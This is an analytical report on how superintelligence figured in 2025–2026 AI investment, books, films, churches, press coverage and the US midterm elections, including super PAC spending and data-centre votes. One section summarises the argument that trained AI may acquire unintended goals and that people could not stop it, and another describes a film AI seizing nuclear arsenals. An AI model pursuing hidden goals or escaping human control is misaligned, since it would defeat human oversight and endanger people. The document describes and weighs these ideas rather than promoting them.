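Buildings last longer than chips, so the true figure is probably lower, but Meta will spend heavily again next year. If the equipment brought in only $25 billion a year, shareholders would lose money on it, even though people were paying billions for something useful.

Competition can have the same effect. If cheaper rivals such as Moonshot offer equally good models, the leading companies have to cut their prices, and most of the benefit goes to customers.

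The internet is the obvious precedent. The Nasdaq fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not pass its old peak until 2015. Amazon lost more than 90% of its value in the same crash. Many of the people who correctly said in 1999 that the internet would transform shopping lost their savings.

Marcus wrote that Anthropic's shares had not moved much in after-hours trading following the Riemann proof, and quoted the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the problem "doesn't help you negotiate a contract better". Marcus believes that AI is still not reliable enough for many uses and not profitable enough to justify the investment. He could be right about both, but they would be better reasons to sell shares than to stop worrying about superintelligence, because a company can lose money for years while its models become more capable.

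ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports the Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao's view that heavy spending on AI has raised productivity in data centres and software companies but hardly anywhere else. If so, investors may have expected too much too soon. Jiang also argues that AI can do only repetitive work that people can write down as rules, such as editing documents. That claim was already hard to believe when the article appeared in October 2026.

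Market prices might in principle show whether investors expect superintelligence. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that people who expected to be either very rich or dead within a few years would save less and borrow more, which would push up interest rates. Rates at the time were too low for many investors to have expected either outcome. But investors can overlook a danger that is already visible. American shares reached a record in February 2020, weeks after the first cases of Covid-19 in the country.

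The week of Wang's post is too confusing to support any such conclusion. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia and returned on Monday morning, and Lichtenberg writes that the AI bubble seemed to burst over the weekend and then inflated again.

A long fall in AI shares could still delay superintelligence by several years. The leading companies need investors' money to build data centres, and if they can't raise it, they may have to run fewer experiments and train smaller models. But the fall wouldn't show whether superintelligence is possible.

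## How do books, films, churches and the press present superintelligence?

The best-known recent American book on superintelligence argues that it would kill everyone. The main documentary leaves the question open. Church leaders talk more about children, work and human dignity, although several discussed the risk of extinction in September 2026. It is hard to show that any of them changed many minds, partly because they often addressed worries that people already had.

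### A bestseller about extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that has studied the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, and Nate Soares is its president. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. Their argument has three main steps:

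1. Developers don't write a modern AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody can reliably read from those numbers what it is aiming at.
2. A system trained this way may end up wanting something its makers never intended. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy, and people then invented sweeteners that provide almost none.
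3. A superintelligence with strange goals would have other uses for the world's resources than keeping people alive, and people could not stop it.

They want an international treaty so strict that nobody could own more than eight of 2024's best AI chips without monitoring.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached seventh place on *The New York Times*' combined nonfiction list and eighth on its hardcover list in September 2025, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a post on LessWrong. These ranks compare the book only with others on sale at the time and don't measure how many copies sold. One commenter noticed that it had few Amazon reviews. According to the publisher's description on Apple Books, *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* listed it among the best books of 2025.

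Yudkowsky and Soares were betting that a blunt book would persuade the public. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts them with people who share their fears but think a moderate tone preserves good relations with government and industry. MIRI, their organization, thinks the public is tired of careful messaging and might rise up against AI if someone made the case plainly. Sales can't show whether bluntness persuades people, because many buyers may already have agreed with the book's title.

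### The Harvard survey

Soares presented the book at Harvard on 11 March 2026, and the audience answered the same questions before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, moderated, so he and Soares were studying the effect of their own event. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for example that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

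The main question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. They also rated their confidence in that answer, and whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Of about 180 people who attended, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match 89 who did both:

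| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 50% | 70% |
| Mean estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Put the risk at 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |
| Agree that the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The change in the median overstates how much the event persuaded people. Because people chose ranges, the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose by 6.4 points. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

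Estimates rose most among the 15 people who had known a little about the subject. Of these, 60% raised their estimates, nobody lowered theirs, and the average rise was 12 points. The average rise was 10 points among those with moderate knowledge and 3 among those who had known a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, but the group is too small to show that experts found the case unconvincing. Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed how much people thought they had known.

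The audience was very unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, though the researchers were not asked to assume unimpeded development. They were also not typical of Harvard, where about 40% of undergraduates agreed with the global-priority statement in 2024, compared with 70% of voters in a national poll in July 2023.

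Those who left early or skipped the second survey may also have been less impressed. If none of the 40 people who answered only beforehand changed their minds, the average rise among all 129 falls to about 4.4 points. Some guests may have felt pressure to agree with the man they had just heard, although their answers were anonymous. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group and did not survey the guests again weeks later. Their survey is decent evidence that an hour of argument can shift the views of some interested newcomers the same evening, but we can infer very little from it about the general public.

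### Films and podcasts

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Its directors, Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, were both expecting children, and the film follows a father-to-be who asks AI's leading figures what kind of world his child will live in. Altman tells him, "No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March." *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026) describes a reaction at the Sundance premiere as half laugh and half gasp.

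The film *The AI Doc* presents extinction and extraordinary benefits as possible futures, without choosing between them. Rotten Tomatoes sums up the critics' view of it as a "balanced inquiry", but also quotes Christy Lemire's complaint that it leaves viewers with "no actual answer" and Ty Burr's that it does not go nearly far enough. In a review from the premiere, Tallerico (2026) concludes that everyone should be talking about AI more often.

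Few people saw *The AI Doc* in a cinema. The Numbers lists its domestic box office as $1,271,825, about half of it from the opening weekend. At $12 a ticket, that is roughly 106,000 tickets, or one for every 2,500 American adults. More people may have watched it at home.

*Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* made about $197 million in the United States and Canada in 2025. In the film, an AI called the Entity takes over the world's nuclear arsenals one country at a time, until Tom Cruise's character traps it. The Entity is at least as hostile as anything in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but Cruise's character outwits it, while they argue that nobody could outwit a superintelligence. Viewers can also enjoy such a film without taking it as a forecast.

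Long podcasts have given the extinction argument more time than most news programmes could. In July 2025, Joe Rogan interviewed the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly destroy humanity. Rogan had about 14.5 million Spotify followers in 2024, though they don't all listen to every episode. He has also interviewed enthusiasts such as Andreessen and Zuckerberg at length. Yudkowsky appeared on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast in October 2025.

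### The pope and superintelligence

Pope Leo XIV, the first American pope, chose his name in May 2025 partly because of AI, since Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), is about AI. In it he calls for regulation, denies that today's AI systems are persons and opposes letting them make lethal decisions in war, but he doesn't discuss AGI or superintelligence.

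Commentators disagreed about whether this omission was a mistake. *What the Pope got wrong*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, calls the result disappointing and points out that the Vatican had discussed AGI and catastrophic risk in January 2025. Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, had also written that superintelligence must not proceed "without sufficient oversight". *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, instead favours the Vatican's approach over that of American policymakers, who it says are "obsessing over science fiction" and ignoring harms that are building up now. Progressives also disagree about whether superintelligence is a distraction.

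The pope spoke directly about extinction on 28 September 2026, on the flight home from France. OSV News' *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026) reports that he could still "sleep at night" but did not think experts' concerns were "fake news". Two weeks earlier, Trump had called AI risk a hoax. The pope said the Vatican was looking for ways to ensure that AI never reached a point where it could "destroy humanity or remove humanity from the conversation". He said he was relatively optimistic, and he did not call for a ban or a pause. Two Catholic specialists had gone a little further the week before, saying the calls for a slowdown were worth heeding (Christian (2026), in *Experts*).

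### Evangelicals and Baptists

American evangelical leaders took a position on superintelligence before most politicians did. In May 2025 about a dozen of them, including Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, published a letter to Trump. They wanted AI that would cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control" (Perrigo, *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*). In another passage, quoted by Fox News, they say they don't want the AI revolution to slow down and that America should try to win the race. These views are compatible if the race is for useful tools, but the signatories don't explain in the letter what the country should do if the fastest way to build better tools also leads to a superintelligence. They asked Trump for an advisory council on such questions (The Christian Post, *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump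 to launch advisory council*).

Most Christian activism on AI has been about dangers other than superintelligence. *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (Chow, 2025) found leaders worried mainly about chatbots that isolate teenagers, the loss of meaningful work and the speed of change. In November 2025, 43 faith leaders asked Congress not to override state AI laws. A network run partly by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, worked privately with the team behind Steve Bannon's podcast and helped shape the final text of Senator Josh Hawley's bill on AI companions.

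After the warnings of September 2026, some Christian writers began writing about the risk of human extinction from AI. In *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, published in *Christianity Today*, Russell Moore (2026) argued that readers should take the heads of AI companies seriously even if they disliked them. Monte (2026) began *What are the odds you should worry about AI?*, an opinion piece for Baptist News Global, with Jacob Coxon's resignation and an insider's estimate that the chance of extinction within a decade was above one in ten.

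Other Baptists were more concerned with what AI is. Delegates to the Alabama Baptists' annual meeting in November adopted a resolution on AI (The Alabama Baptist's *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (2026)). *'No machine bears the image of God'* (Yaffee, 2026) reports the state mission board's message that AI is a tool and does not supersede faith in God. Calling AI a tool doesn't make it safe, since people can lose control of a tool.

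Religious critics help conservatives who want limits on AI. Nicastro writes that Trump's defenders had begun to blame scepticism about AI on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time and has many followers around San Francisco. They would find it much harder to blame that movement for the views of the pope or a Baptist convention. White evangelicals also make up roughly a quarter of American voters, as Chow notes, so Republicans can't easily ignore them.

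### How the press covers it

The best-known studies of AI in the news predate ChatGPT, so they can't show how often reporters now mention superintelligence or extinction. A 2017 analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* articles, by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, found that coverage of AI had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but that worries about losing control of it had grown in the preceding years. In 2019, Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues found that articles in five American newspapers mostly treated AI as a business or science story and mentioned its benefits more often than its risks.

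A 2018 study by the Reuters Institute at Oxford is the most informative about sources, although it covers British media. Nearly 60% of articles were about companies' products and announcements, and a third of the sources worked in industry, almost twice as many as worked in universities. Some coverage in September 2026 looked similar, with headlines that named Altman, Musk and Amodei, but by then the subject was also political. A few headlines can't show what was typical, so researchers would have to record who was quoted in a random sample of articles.

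### Does culture change opinion or follow it?

Pew's polling gives little sign that the book or the documentary changed national opinion. Most of the rise in concern came by 2023, before either was out, and the figure barely changed between June 2025 and June 2026, when both appeared. But Pew's question was about AI in daily life, so fear of extinction could have risen without changing the figure.

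Even a much bigger film might not have changed national opinion. Anthony Leiserowitz studied *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film about climate change that about a tenth of American adults saw in cinemas. Viewers were more worried about the climate than people who hadn't seen it, but he found no measurable shift in opinion nationally.

The evidence that preachers and writers respond to public concern is clearer. *AI Has a God Problem*, a *Wall Street Journal* article (Higgins, 2026), describes a sermon in which Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina, fitted AI into the Book of Revelation and warned that "AI wants to be God". Hutchinson said that questions from his congregation of about 150 had prompted the sermon, and that in roughly 50 years of preaching he had never heard so much anxiety about anything else. Influence probably runs both ways, since the sermon may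 have made the people who came with questions more frightened.

The best evidence that media influence people's views comes from experiments. Hoes and Gilardi's participants became more concerned about catastrophe after reading headlines about it, and the Harvard newcomers raised their estimates. Old films may shape what people picture more than what they believe. Pew's respondents who mentioned *The Terminator* may have been using a familiar example to explain a fear they got elsewhere.

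A book or film can also affect policy by reaching a few powerful people. Joe Biden watched an earlier *Mission: Impossible* film about the Entity in 2023, some months before he signed his order on AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned, he "saw plenty more to worry about". But Biden's staff had been working on AI policy for months, so the film probably made little difference to the order. The religious network's work on Hawley's bill is a stronger example of influence because its members helped write the text, though the bill is about children's chatbots, not superintelligence.

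## Did superintelligence matter in the 2026 elections?

Fear of superintelligence probably decided very few votes in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Voters were more concerned about data centres and the cost of living. Superintelligence mattered more to some donors, who gave tens of millions of dollars partly because they thought advanced AI could be catastrophic.

### Who paid, and for what?

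A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million by 6 November. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker that puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Post-election reports were due on 3 December and may change both figures.

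| Groups | Main donors | What they wanted | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and similar groups | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Light regulation, and one federal law that overrides state AI laws | $27.9 million |
| Public First and its allies | Anthropic ($40 million to an affiliated nonprofit); Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Binding safety rules for companies that build frontier models | $44.4 million, including the populists |
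| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together (populists) | AI company employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make AI companies' money toxic for politicians | Included above |

Only Public First's aims had much to do with superintelligence. Populists such as Casar mainly object to who controls AI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that Leading the Future wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them.

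The AI industry was also divided, with Anthropic giving money to one side and OpenAI's president giving to the other. The groups that wanted stricter rules spent about 61% of the total.

The two main networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a Democrat running for a House seat in New York City. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The spending figures come from Sledge's analysis of federal campaign finance records for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

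Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Bores, some of it on advertising about issues other than AI policy. One early advertisement attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a software company with contracts from the immigration agency ICE, although a Palantir co-founder was among Leading the Future's own backers. Public First spent nearly twice as much to support Bores, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a friendlier member of Congress by defeating Bores.

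### Who won?

Leading the Future backed candidates in three competitive general election races, for a Senate seat in South Carolina and House seats in Montana and North Carolina, and all three lost. Most of its winners were in safe seats. It also backed Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who beat a Republican supported by Public First.

Public First supported candidates from both parties. Gage names four Democrats who won with its help, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law on safety plans and incident reports. Four of the Republicans the group supported lost, but Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won.

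The populists had the best record on paper. In the general election, Tomorrow Together targeted six candidates and Guardrails Alliance targeted five, and all of them lost. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 targets were ten people. Two of the ten were also the two House candidates whose defeats count against Leading the Future's record.

These records don't show that the money had any effect, because the groups chose their races and Democrats did very well almost everywhere, flipping more than 40 House seats. Gage names 13 candidates whom Leading the Future or Public First backed in the general election. All seven losers were Republicans, and five of the six winners were Democrats. Nine of the populists' ten targets were Republicans, and the tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat. A Democratic wave can't explain his defeat, but one race is very little evidence.

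If each of the ten targets had had an even chance of losing, all ten would have lost only about once in a thousand elections. But suppose that the groups picked Republicans in trouble, and that each had an 85% chance of losing without any outside money:

0.85¹⁰ = 0.20

The chance that all ten would lose is then about one in five. The true chance is probably higher, because this estimate treats the races as independent, and a national swing pushes many candidates in the same direction. A group can also improve its record by backing people who are almost certain to win, as Leading the Future did in safe seats. That may still be worth the money if it makes future members of Congress grateful to the group.

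A better test would compare the targeted districts with similar ones where the groups spent nothing. If Republicans lost eight points in both, the money probably did little. Earlier research gives some reason to expect that. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, mostly on canvassing, calls and mail, and estimated that the average effect on which candidate people chose in general elections was zero. They found larger effects in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't just follow their party.

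### A race in Pennsylvania

Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Republican from north-eastern Pennsylvania, was one of Tomorrow Together's six targets. His Democratic opponent was Paige Cognetti, the mayor of Scranton. In one of her own advertisements, Cognetti compared the companies behind the data centres with those that had exploited the region in the past, presumably coal companies. She said the earlier companies had "taken what they wanted" and left local people to deal with the mess (quoted in Garekar (2026), *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*).

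Cognetti's advertisement was already running in August, before Amodei's essay. It attacks companies that use up a place and leave. Nearly the same advertisement could have been made about a landfill, and a voter could agree with all of it without having heard of superintelligence. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews likewise called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

Bresnahan lost, but he had won the seat by less than two points in 2024, and his opponents had attacked him since 2025 over his stock trades. He would probably have lost in such a strong Democratic year even if nobody had mentioned AI.

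### What did the exit poll measure?

Gage reports that 56% of voters told NBC's exit poll that "AI and data centers" were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes the same answer as being about "AI data centers". The wording matters because "AI and data centers" could include superintelligence, while "AI data centers" covers only buildings. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also uses "AI data centers" and reports that over half of voters called them a major factor. The networks have long shared one exit poll, so NBC and CBS are probably reporting the same question, which was probably about buildings.

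Even if the question did mention AI separately, the answers would show very little about superintelligence. Voters worried about electricity bills, a shortage of office jobs or extinction could all have given the same answer. The 56% is therefore at most an upper limit on the share of voters for whom superintelligence was a major factor, and the true share could be as low as zero. To narrow this range, pollsters would have to ask about data centres, jobs and loss of control separately, or ask people to explain their answers.

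Other polls found that very few voters put the subject first. In an NBC News poll in October, 3% called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their vote, and AI came last, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). These results are compatible with the exit poll because a voter can call several things major factors but name only one as the most important. *Reason* adds that some people who named the cost of living may have been thinking partly of the effect of data centres on electricity prices.

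An issue can be a major factor for voters without changing anyone's vote. CBS News found that most opponents of local data centres voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed them and still voted Republican. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. Climate Power, which sponsored the poll, has an interest in that result, and voters who already preferred Democrats may simply have trusted them on this issue too.

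### What did people vote on in the local measures?

Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of data centres and other developments.

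These votes are much better evidence of public dislike of data centres than the exit poll is, because the votes had legal or political consequences. But none was on superintelligence. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by four survey researchers, mentions a 180-day moratorium in Maine, a ban in Ohio, and a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage. The 41 places were also not a random sample, since such measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already fighting over a project.

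Someone who fears superintelligence could have had a good reason to vote against a data centre, because training very capable models takes huge amounts of computing power. A local ban does little to limit computing power if the company can build in the next county, but many bans could slow AI development, whatever the voters' reasons were.

### Electricity bills or superintelligence?

People who oppose data centres rarely mention superintelligence when pollsters ask them why. Fortune (2026) reports a survey of 6,872 registered voters by Milltown Partners, in which 67% pointed to rising energy bills and 59% to AI's gains going mostly to companies. In an August survey described in Talking Points Memo, 1,000 adults answered in their own words, and 28% mentioned environmental damage and 15% their quality of life. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*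 reports that when Gallup asked a similar open question in April, 50% of those concerned about local data centres mentioned the drain on resources, including 18% who mentioned water.

Pollsters disagree about which ordinary reason for opposing data centres matters most. The head of Embold Research told Pluribus News that growing opposition was "mostly about energy costs". Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) found that support depended most on whether people thought a data centre would make their community a better place to live. People might name their electricity bill because it is easier to explain than a vague unease about AI.

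There is some evidence of such unease. ITIF, a technology think tank, found in August that most Americans supported data centres for online banking or video streaming, but fewer supported them for training AI. Data centres for banking also use electricity and make noise, so some people must object to AI itself. But they may worry more about jobs or privacy than about a machine escaping human control. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said voters "felt like the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control".

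The timing is the strongest evidence that superintelligence was not the main cause of opposition to data centres. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* found that support for building data centres across the country fell from 65% of voters in March 2025 to about 36% in April 2026, while opposition rose from 14% to 53%. The attack on Hugging Face came three months later and Amodei's call for a slowdown five months later. Those events may have added to the opposition, but they can't have caused most of it.

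Anger about data centres was only one of several reasons for the Democrats' victory. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, also lists high prices, the war in Iran and the president's party's usual losses in midterms. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, argues that data centres mattered in New Jersey's second district, where Democrats won unexpectedly. Jeff Van Drew, who held that seat, was one of the Republicans who contradicted Trump about AI risk in September, so taking the danger seriously was evidently not enough to keep the seat Republican.

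### What does it mean for 2028?

The most likely presidential candidates had changed their positions before anyone voted. Newsom and Moore announced their AI plans in September, and Vance gave his half-sceptical defence of AI the same month. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, another possible Democratic candidate, had grown more sceptical of data centres as his re-election approached. These shifts show how the candidates read the polls, but are only weak evidence of what they concluded from the election result.

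Candidates for governor who opposed data centres had mixed results. Shapiro turned against data centres and won, while Greg Abbott turned against them in Texas and lost. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all campaigned hard against data centres. But Reason reports that Democrats who emphasised the issue in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that these Democrats couldn't stand out because Republicans opposed data centres too. Another possibility is that Democrats used the issue more in districts that were harder to win.

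No prominent race tested whether supporting a ban on superintelligence would win or lose votes. A candidate can run against data centres in 2028 without taking any position on superintelligence. Mamo doesn't want a national ban on data centres, because some places need the investment. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, thinks 2026 was "just the beginning of AI driving election cycles". He wants a federal agency that can evaluate AI systems before companies deploy them.

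The donors plan to keep spending. Leading the Future has more than $20 million left and says that "2028 will show who actually cares", although Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First's Brad Carson said "We showed our might". Guardrails Alliance still wants to make AI money "politically toxic". If the group succeeds, candidates may start refusing Public First's money too, since much of it comes from Anthropic.
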